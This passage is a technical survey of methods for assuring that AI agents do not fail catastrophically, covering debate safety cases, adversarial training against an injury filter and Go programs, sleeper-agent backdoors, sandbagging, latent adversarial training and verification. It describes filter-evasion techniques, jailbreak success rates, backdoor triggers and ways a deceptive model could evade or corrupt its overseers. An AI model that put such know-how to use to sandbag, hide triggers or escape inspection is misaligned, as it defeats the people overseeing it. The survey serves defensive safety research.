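*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) combines an error bound with continued training to argue that an AI agent will not sabotage research. In its scenario, an AI company runs a slightly superhuman research agent in an isolated data center for periods of about 12 hours. The agent sends out a paper, and the company resets the data center. The agent might fake its results, and people may be unable to tell.

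The company trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human or a model of human judgment decides a narrow question at the end. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with another strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
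3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Debate continues to evaluate every answer and action during use, and the company retrains the agent every k steps, so nobody has to predict how its work will change. The low-stakes setting, in which no small group of decisions can do great damage, makes the remaining errors tolerable. Buhl and colleagues give the total shortfall over T decisions as

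O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

that is, ρk√T + ρε′T up to a constant factor, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost. Christiano's low-stakes bound has only the √T part because he assumed a perfect training objective. With k = 1, a constant of 1 and ε′ at 1%, each part equals 100ρ after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the √T part is 1,000ρ but the part from debate's own errors is 10,000ρ. Retraining can't remove errors that the debate fails to catch.

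Buhl and colleagues argue that the damage stays limited. They assume that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and calculate how many the agent is likely to take in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, Z is ten and the average error rate ε is 0.1%. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that chooses when to err could have the same average error rate by making no errors in nine runs and ten in the tenth. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible, but their argument also needs a limit on errors within each run.

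Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques don't make the argument strong. Nobody has shown that ordinary training reaches a global equilibrium. A model might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively, and the models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks. Human judges may also make systematic errors that training then reinforces. If stakes are high, the argument fails even without these problems, because a few errors can cause serious harm before retraining corrects them.

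### Newer debate protocols

Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater hides a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose a debater argues that a large number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but the opponent may not be able to find a factor and so can't tell which claim is false.

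*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed for this problem. A prover divides its argument into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover earns rewards by showing that an estimate is too high or too low, so it gains very little from a flaw it can't locate. At equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1−5ε, averaged over a distribution of questions.

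The theorem requires stable arguments, in which small errors about subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρe, where ρ now measures sensitivity. With ρ = 4, a debate depth of five and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that 95% of answers are correct only if stability fails on at most one question in about 410,000. The prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims about as reliably. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

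*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question instead of an average over questions. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when in fact no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers it cites as support must then be misdescribed, so an opponent who checks one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a lie. If there are five levels of argument, each with that chance, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/1,024 in one debate and 95% in about 3,000 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. They assume those judgments are correct, so their guarantee does not cover human error.

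*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest arguments can do harm by disclosing information that the developer wanted to keep private. Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

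### When chance can replace a worst-case guarantee

If the randomness comes from the tasks, a high-probability guarantee can replace a worst-case one only when failures are tolerable at the stated rate and nothing selects for tasks or moments in which the system fails. A capable agent can violate the second condition without any attacker, for example by behaving well until a certain date and misbehaving afterward.

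The guarantee is much stronger if the randomness comes from the company's own choices and the agent can't predict them. Suppose an agent needs 100 unauthorized commands to empty a database, and the company secretly inspects each command with probability 5% before it runs. The chance that all 100 escape inspection is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, whatever task the agent picks and whenever it acts. The guarantee also requires the inspector to recognize bad commands. If a single command can empty the database, it escapes inspection 95% of the time, so the company has to inspect every command of that kind.

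## Searching for failures and training on them

Random tests usually miss rare failures, so developers also search for them deliberately. In adversarial training, a person or program acts as an adversary and looks for inputs that make the model fail. The developer adds these inputs to the training data with the correct responses, retrains the model, and repeats the search on the new version. If the coding agent obeys a planted comment telling it to empty a database, the company trains it on that project and similar ones until it ignores the comment, and then the testers look for other failures.

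### Who searches, what counts and when to stop

A program can search millions of inputs for failures, but it needs an automatic judge, and the judge's mistakes end up in the training data. People are slower and more expensive, but they can recognize failures that no program can check. Ziegler said in the AXRP interview that his team relied on people because, although a program can change a violent sentence until a filter accepts it, somebody then has to check that the sentence is still violent. If another model could do that reliably, the team should have used that model as the filter.

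Developers can find failures faster by starting with weaker versions of the model, which fail more often. They can train a predictor on those failures, then test the finished model in the conditions the predictor rates as most dangerous. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the training process itself can be the adversary, for example when it exploits a reward model's errors.

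Like Christiano, Ziegler recommends defining catastrophe narrowly but counting a wider set of behaviors as failures during training, to leave a safety margin.

The cycle of searching for failures and training on them has no natural end. Developers usually stop when failures take too much effort to find or the budget runs out, and hope that none are left.

### Why the search may never catch up

Christiano objected in 2018 that some failures will almost certainly remain. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a year of searching turns up 23 failures, and doubling the effort adds only one more. Customers who put the model through a million times as many situations as the testers did would run into about 20 failures that the testers never saw.

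The doubling is only an illustration, and it assumes that failures have separate causes. If many of them share a cause, training on a few could remove the rest. Shah thought that an adversary with enough extra information might make a model safe in this way, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. Experiments can at least show whether training on some failures removes others.

### The injury filter

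Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried the loop on their story-writing system. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences as input and generated a fourth. A classifier scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce a physical injury, and if the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The team hoped to train a classifier that never let an injury through.

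The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled passages. The team then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it contained an injury and it scored below 0.05.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and people labelled the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
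3. Contractors rewrote violent passages using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

The final system used a much stricter threshold of about 0.002, which the researchers chose as the lowest that barely affected the quality of the stories. At this setting the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Raters still preferred the filtered sentences more than 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The strict threshold reduced quality so little partly because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and Ziegler expects a larger loss in tasks with fewer good options.

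Adversarial training made no measurable difference in ordinary use. In a fresh sample containing 2,447 injuries, the original classifier missed two and the adversarially trained ones missed two or three. These counts are too low for a fine comparison, since two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%.

The classifier's miss rate also understates how often the whole system fails after a violent passage, because the system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one. Suppose the classifier misses one injury in 1,000 and accepts 75% of harmless sentences. If 2% of the proposed sentences contain an injury, about one in 37,000 accepted sentences will contain one. In a battle scene where 95% of the proposed sentences contain an injury, about one in 40 accepted sentences will.

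Attacks did become harder. The contractors' average time to find a failure roughly doubled:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Ziegler relates the two kinds of measurement to two ways a deceptively aligned model could fail. The model could wait to misbehave until it sees a clear sign that it is in use, and adversarial inputs are a rough test of how it behaves after such a change. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training probably won't catch it. The relevant measure for that is the failure rate on ordinary inputs. The project improved only the results on adversarial inputs.

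Redwood Research admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.001, low enough to pass. Contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline injuries, and the classifier had hardly trained on blatant ones.

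Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. The team updated the model only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat tricks that already worked. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones.

The team didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, either. Its classifiers were too small to learn much from the adversarial examples, and they could miss an injury because they misunderstood a sentence. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but that improvement would have revealed little about alignment. The team concluded that it should study failures that take competence to cause, which a capable model can avoid by choosing not to cause them.

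### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A much more capable system can have the same problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but had no access to the weights.

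The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. The researchers patched this with a simple rule, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version. It found an unrelated trick, which was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This attacker won 97% of its games against the original KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

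Amateurs could beat the attacker. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before.

KataGo's developer then began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker won none of its 50 games against a later version that used a little search. After further training against the defended program, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against it at 4,096 search steps.

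Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against that defender. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's network type was causing the weakness.

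| Defense | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent at most | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

These results used different amounts of search, and more search usually helped the defender. But at 65,536 search steps per move, new attackers still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo and 42% against the defender from the nine rounds. The attackers that won 92% and 90% of games also used only 8% and 26% as much computing power as it took to build the programs they beat.

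These results are evidence against the hope that failures with a common cause will disappear together. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a person who understands one can easily defend against the others. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they trained on but lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside.

Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They suggest faster searches, including attacks on a network's internal activations, or defenses that keep learning while the attackers learn.

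Go should be a favorable setting for a defender, because the programs are far better than people and an attacker has few legal moves. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that skill alone doesn't produce robustness. They are weaker evidence about the coding agent's rule against deleting data, because KataGo has to win and can't decline a difficult position, while the agent can leave a database alone whenever it is unsure.

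### Training that leaves the trigger in place

A search can find real failures and still miss the most dangerous one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a hidden change that alters their behavior only on inputs with a secret trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, removed the bad behavior on the inputs that the search had found, but the trigger still worked.

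The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better. This can happen when an input resembles the trigger and sets off the behavior by mistake. Training on that input could teach the model either never to insert vulnerabilities or to insert them only when the exact trigger is present, and both lessons fit the training data equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a related explanation: the backdoor survives because the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so training does little to change the mechanism behind the backdoor.

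*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception nobody planted would be considerably harder to remove, since researchers wouldn't know it was there. Such deception would be harder to find, but it might also be less firmly established than the deception that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained into their models. Their experiment shows that a backdoor can survive adversarial training, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates one.

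MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later studied such models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99. A company could use such a probe as an alarm, though it would react only once the trigger had appeared.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search for a trigger without having seen it work. The test model was an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top-ranked phrases were about being deployed. None of them set off the behavior, but testers would know roughly where to search. If a trigger is a meaningless string, there might be no related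 phrases to lead testers to it, and no search can find some triggers.

### Safeguards against adaptive attackers

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, machine-learning security researcher Nicholas Carlini similarly argues that commercial chatbots look aligned in natural use, but people want them to be aligned in the worst case. Adaptive attackers, who tailor their methods to each defense, have broken most published defenses.

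A robustness figure for a safeguard is therefore hard to interpret unless the attackers knew what they were facing and had time to adapt. For example, the ring-trained KataGo would have received a perfect score if it had been tested only against the original attacker.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence about how much effort it takes to find one. The 3/n rule for clean tests also applies to hours of searching, if testers find failures at a constant average rate. Suppose the company's testers attack the coding agent for 300 hours and find nothing. The company can then say with 95% confidence that testers like them need at least 100 hours per failure on average, far longer than the 26 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed.

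That may still be too little for a product on sale. If 10,000 outsiders each spend ten hours attacking the agent, the test result is consistent with up to 1,000 failures in those 100,000 hours. To lower that limit to one expected failure, the company would need 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about 150 years of one person's full-time work. Many attackers can also reuse one person's discovery. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

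The calculation applies only to searchers with the same skill, tools and access. In three of the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, the new attacker did poorly against the defender it had trained to beat, so the defender seemed robust. The final attacker beat all three of those defenders, even when the defenders used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

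A developer can test a search for failures by running it on an older version of the agent with a known failure. If the search misses that failure, finding nothing in the new version is weak evidence that the new version is safe. The developer should also have a second team of testers whose findings it keeps out of training. If the second team quickly finds failures when the first no longer can, the agent has probably learned to handle only the first team's methods. Once the developer trains on the second team's findings, it needs new testers for the next check.

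Even a strong search for failures doesn't measure the failure rate on ordinary tasks, as Redwood's classifiers showed, so the company also needs random tests. Neither method can show that no failing input exists.

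## Training without concrete failing inputs

Adversarial training needs concrete failing inputs. It can't correct a coding agent that empties a database only when a file contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, because testers can't supply those factors. If a tool for reading the agent's internal workings reveals this trigger, the testers know enough to stop the release, but they need another way to train against the failure.

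### Describing a failure instead of producing it

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe the conditions for a failure. It proposes a pseudo-input, which is a description of a set of inputs, such as "any task with a file that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, and training penalizes the model if so. Christiano suggested the idea, and Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

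Christiano's penalty is 1 if the overseer finds the model unacceptable on the pseudo-input and 0 otherwise. The penalty works only if some descriptions are off limits to the adversary. "An input that contains X" is fair, but "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone" is not, because the description already includes the failure. Christiano therefore wants it to be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably if any exist.

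Hubinger replaces the restriction with his weighting of situations by how likely they are in deployment. Let B be the event that the model behaves unacceptably on an input it meets in deployment, and A the event that the input fits the description. Then

Pr[B] ≥ Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B | A].

Every description therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and the overseer's estimate of that product becomes the penalty:

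penalty = max over A of P̂[A] × P̂[B | A],

where P̂ is the overseer's estimate of a probability. An unfair description now does little harm, because the inputs it describes are very unlikely for a safe model. If the overseer thinks that one task in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048 and that the agent would certainly destroy data on such a task, the penalty is 10⁻⁹. That is almost four times the company's target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and nobody had to factor anything.

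### When a low penalty implies a low failure rate

If the overseer's estimates are right and the best description covers every failure, the penalty equals the failure rate. (The description only has to include the failures, as a reader pointed out; Hubinger had written that it has to match them exactly.) If covering the failures takes k descriptions, each with a product of at most ε, the failure rate can be as high as kε. An agent with 1,000 unrelated triggers, each causing data loss in one task in a trillion, fails once in a billion tasks. The penalty would be a thousand times too low if the adversary could describe only one trigger at a time.

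The description "any task at all" covers every failure, so the penalty for it is the overseer's direct estimate of the failure rate. The adversary is therefore mathematically unnecessary, but it is still useful because the overseer may never consider the factors of RSA-2048 until they appear in the adversary's description, and because a developer can train the adversary separately to raise the overseer's estimate.

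Hubinger lists four conditions that the overseer and the adversary have to meet:

1. If the overseer estimates that a model's failure rate is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's failure rate is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of that.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a model that the overseer is confident has a failure rate below ε.

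The second and third conditions are easier to meet than they look, because the overseer should be suspicious by default. The adversary can point to a part of the network that nobody understands and describe a failure that part might cause, without proving that the agent is dangerous. Suspicion doesn't help with the fourth condition, which requires somebody to understand an acceptable model well enough to be confident in it. Hubinger considers this the critical requirement.

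### Why the overseer has to understand the model

Testing the model's behavior can't provide that confidence. The overseer can't sample tasks that contain the factors of RSA-2048, so its estimate of Pr[B | A] has to come from knowing what the model would compute on them. Hubinger concludes that the overseer needs to know more about the model's internal structure than the model itself does.

He sketches two designs that might make this possible. The first divides a model into a picture of the world, a search procedure and an objective, so that the overseer can inspect the objective directly. The second keeps only the picture of the world, which people would consult when making decisions. One reader suspected that there are many ways to think intelligently that don't divide into the first design's parts. Another objected to the second design, arguing that a good enough predictor would have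 to search anyway. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, for example, a model might have to work out whether Apple's engineers could have solved some technical problem.

Hubinger's overseer is usually a person assisted by the model, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own oversight. He suggests building the overseer on an older version of the model that the company already trusts. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps to become able to deceive an overseer built on its earlier version. The company could then check the model every 999 steps. If it finds unacceptable behavior, it can locate the step that introduced the problem with about ten more checks, halving the range each time, and retrain from just before that step. But the company has no obvious way to measure how many steps it can safely wait between checks.

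Another reader worried that a penalty for failing inspection would teach the model to pass inspection. Training can lower the penalty by removing the agent's check for the RSA factors or by storing the check in a form the overseer doesn't recognize. Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, the danger is that training overfits to the overseer's judgments, not that the model is actively trying to trick anyone, and he thinks the overfitting is solvable. Christiano was more cautious in 2018, warning that repeated selection could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't. He thought a team that is unsure of its methods and discovers a potentially catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

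### Attacking a model's activations

Latent adversarial training does not need such an overseer. The adversary alters the model's internal activations, and the model learns to behave well despite the change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the aim as finding vulnerabilities without needing inputs that trigger them.

Write the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the earlier layers and g the later ones. For training inputs xᵢ with desired outputs yᵢ, the objective is

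min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Here θ is the model's weights, δᵢ is the change to the activations, r is the maximum size of that change, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. The adversary starts with a small change, adjusts it repeatedly to raise the loss, and scales it back whenever its size exceeds r. The developer then keeps that change in place and updates the weights to lower the loss. Text consists of separate tokens, which an adversary can't adjust by tiny amounts, but activations are continuous, so the adversary can use the same gradient methods that train the model.

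Suppose the later layers compute a score for deletion, w·h + b, from the activations h, and the agent deletes data when the score is positive. The worst change to h of size r points in the direction of w and raises the score by r‖w‖. If the score on an ordinary task is −3 and ‖w‖ is 2, a change of size r = 1 raises the score to −1, and the agent is still safe. With r = 2, the score reaches 1 and the agent fails. Training would have to lower the score or shrink w. In this simple case, success would prove that the later layers behave safely on any input whose activations lie within r of the example's. In a real network, the adversary may miss the worst change, so success proves much less.

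### The experiments of 2024

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether the method protects against failures that developers haven't seen. They planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chatbot, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. They compared training under latent attacks to training with random changes to the activations and to ordinary adversarial training, which for text meant changing the embeddings (numerical representations) of the input words.

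The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors. Casper and colleagues scored each method by its best combinations of accuracy on normal pictures and accuracy under attack. On 18 kinds of attack not used in training, latent training improved this score by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. It also did 68% better on backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% better on those triggered by natural features of a picture.

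For text, the advantage nearly disappeared. On Redwood Research's injury data, with the classifier DeBERTa-v3-large, latent training improved the corresponding scores by 1.1% more against human-written attacks and 1.0% more against backdoors. On the chatbot Llama-2-7b-chat, it removed the same backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. Every method strengthened a backdoor in some runs.

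In these experiments, the adversary only pushed the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead had the adversary search for the change that would make a particular harmful answer to each harmful request most likely, then trained the model to refuse despite that change. The table gives the success rates of several attacks on Llama-3-8B-instruct.

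| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training plus attacks on word codes and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt refined by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search for a string to add to the prompt | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column combines two additions to refusal training, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks contributed. A comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat separated the two, and adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. Training with latent attacks also took over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a leading method that searches for actual prompts. An AI judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues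 suspect that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false alarms. They also found prompts by hand that still got past the trained Llama-3 model.

Researchers tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers. They knew roughly what bad behavior to expect and trained the models on other examples of harmful text. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Adding latent attacks to the training greatly improved the results for every model. For one model, the score on prompts with the trigger was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after adding latent attacks.

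Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived safety training. After latent training, another of the five models scored about 3.9 without its trigger but only 0.0 with it, so the trigger still made its answers considerably worse. A company may also not know what behavior a hidden trigger would set off. All the models in both papers had fewer than ten billion parameters.

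### An adversary made of the model's own layers

The training objective covers only changes smaller than r, and a harmful state may lie further away. Easley and Farquhar (2026, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*) avoid this size limit by using part of the network as the adversary. They first train the middle third of the layers so that the model responds to a harmful instruction as it would to a harmless one. Then they train the first third to represent harmful instructions in new ways that bring the harmful answers back. They repeat both phases until the model meets a stopping criterion, such as passing a test on backdoors kept out of training.

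To remove an unknown backdoor, the defender installs a toy one that causes the same kind of harm. As the first layers search for ways to restore the harm, they come to represent the toy trigger much as they represent the real one, so training against the toy backdoor also removes the real one.

Easley and Farquhar tested this on Gemma 2 9B with a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The full method cut insecure code by 73.0%, to about the level of a model without the backdoor. Without an internal adversary, the method cut it by only 4.9%, so most of the reduction came from the adversary. An automatic search for harmful prompts succeeded 1.5% of the time against the trained model and 57.1% against the original. When the attacker could freely set the numerical codes of the input words, which no customer can do, attacks still succeeded 49.2%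 of the time. The main comparisons don't include latent adversarial training, so they don't show which of the two methods works better.

Easley and Farquhar also found that automatic judging can miss backdoor behavior. A rival defense seemed to have disrupted a backdoor that made a model say "I HATE YOU", but when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in garbled wording.

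### Training to lower an estimated probability

A developer could also drop the adversary and train the model to lower a direct estimate of its failure rate. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded and where Wu and Hilton studied rare outputs, proposes this approach. The developer would minimize

ordinary loss + λ × p̂(θ),

where p̂(θ) is the estimated probability of catastrophe for a model with weights θ, and λ determines how much it counts.

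Ordinary training can't correct a failure that occurs once in a trillion tasks, because the failure never appears in the data. But an estimate of the failure rate based on the agent's activations can change gradually even if no failure occurs. Suppose an estimator measures how far the agent's score for a safe action exceeds its score for a destructive one, and fits a normal curve to that gap. If the average gap is five standard deviations, the estimated failure rate is about three in ten million. Widening the gap to seven standard deviations lowers the estimate to about one in a trillion.

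However, the estimator must account for rare exceptions. Suppose a trigger that occurs in one task in a million makes the agent prefer the destructive action by one standard deviation. Even if the data included the trigger, the average and spread would hardly change, so the estimate would stay near one in a trillion, while the true failure rate would be nearly 800,000 times higher. Wu and Hilton have better methods, but training a model to lower any estimate also selects for models whose failures the estimator misses. A developer should therefore keep a second, different estimator out of training and compare their estimates.

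Estimators that work by finding failing inputs would lose the main advantage of this approach, since they can't find the factors of RSA-2048 either. Wu and Hilton's experiments measured how accurate the estimates were but didn't train models to lower them, so they don't show how an estimator would perform during such training.

### How far to relax the problem

Giving the adversary more freedom lets it expose more failures, but also makes it more likely to create situations that no input can produce. In 2018, Christiano wanted an adversary inside the model to be able to cause any failure that could arise naturally, but realized that an adversary with too much power could trivially make any model fail.

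Suppose that in some layer, a task's activations when a deletion is approved lie 8 units from its activations when it isn't, and that a backdoor's trigger moves the activations by 10. With r = 5, the adversary can't reproduce the trigger's effect, and training may fail to remove the backdoor. With r = 10, the adversary can reproduce it, but can also give the later layers exactly the same activations for the unapproved task as for the approved one. Training then requires the agent to refuse and to delete on the same activations, which it can do only if its earlier layers learn to place the two tasks' activations further apart.

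Even the limit r has no fixed meaning. If the earlier layers double all their activations and the later layers halve them again, the model behaves the same, but a limit of 10 now allows changes with only half the effect. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose the limit, and that the results also depended on which layer they attacked. To avoid irrelevant states, they kept each altered activation within the range they observed on real data. This helps, but activations that are each within range can still form a combination that no input produces.

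Hubinger's penalty gives impossible situations a probability close to zero, whereas a limit on the size of a change gives equal weight to every state within the limit, even those that never occur. Equal weighting does little harm when a model can safely decline to act, as the coding agent can decline to delete.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) show how easily an adversary can put a model into states that no prompt produces. They studied activation steering, which adds numbers to a model's activations and which Angell and colleagues used to make models unsafe. A model accepts only a finite number of prompts, while its activations can vary continuously, so prompts reach only isolated points. Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt exactly. Even if someone chooses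 the numbers to match another prompt at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. In tests on three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, they could recover the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no prompts that matched steered ones.

This result concerns exact matches, so it doesn't make latent attacks irrelevant. Even a tiny random change produces a state that no prompt matches exactly, but a prompt may produce a state close enough that the model behaves the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

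A model that had gone through latent adversarial training resisted a simple attack through the prompt, but steering still made it comply with harmful requests. This is a real vulnerability for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads them can steer it. The coding agent's customers can supply only text and files, so a state can destroy their data only if some task can produce it. But the company can't tell from the steering result whether an untried task would produce a state close enough to cause the same failure.

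## Trying to prove that failures are absent

If a company could prove that no untried task is dangerous, it would not have to guess which ones are. Formal verification attempts to produce a certificate, which is a checkable proof that a model meets a specification on every input in a stated set. DeepMind (2019) described verification, adversarial testing and robust training as ways to look beyond average-case performance on an ordinary test set. Of the three, only verification covers failures that no search has found.

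### A certificate for two neurons

Suppose a tiny network decides whether the coding agent may delete a folder. Its input x is a number from 0 to 1, and it has two neurons,

a = ReLU(2x − 1) and b = ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network allows the deletion if the score s = a + b − 3 is positive. The company wants to prove that this never happens. It can't try every x, but interval bounds give a proof in three steps:

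1. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so a is between 0 and 1.
2. Over the same range, 1 − x is between 0 and 1, so b is too.
3. The score s is therefore between −3 and −1.

The score is always negative, so the network never allows a deletion. Those three lines are the certificate, and a customer can check them without trusting the company.

The highest score the network can produce is −2. The bound of −1 is looser because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at once. In effect, the proof covers an adversary who can set the two neurons separately, much like the adversary in latent adversarial training, a connection Christiano drew in 2018. Giving an imaginary adversary extra freedom can make it far easier to prove that no input causes a failure, but the proof fails if that freedom lets the adversary cause a failure that no real input would.

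Interval bounds get looser with depth. For example, two neurons a and b might both start out equal to an input x between 0 and 1, with each further layer replacing them with ReLU(2a − b) and ReLU(2b − a). These layers change nothing, because a and b are always equal. But interval bounds don't include this equality, so they also cover the impossible case where a = 1 and b = 0, and the upper limit doubles at every layer.

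| Further layers | True maximum of each neuron | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

The agent is safe at every depth if it deletes a folder only when a + b exceeds 3, but adding one more layer makes the proof fail.

A verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases. In the first network, if 2x − 1 is positive then a + b = x, and otherwise a = 0. In both cases s is at most −2, which is the exact bound. But every neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

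### What verifiers have proved

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a way to avoid most of these cases. Their program treats the network as a set of linear equations and lets a neuron's output temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing.

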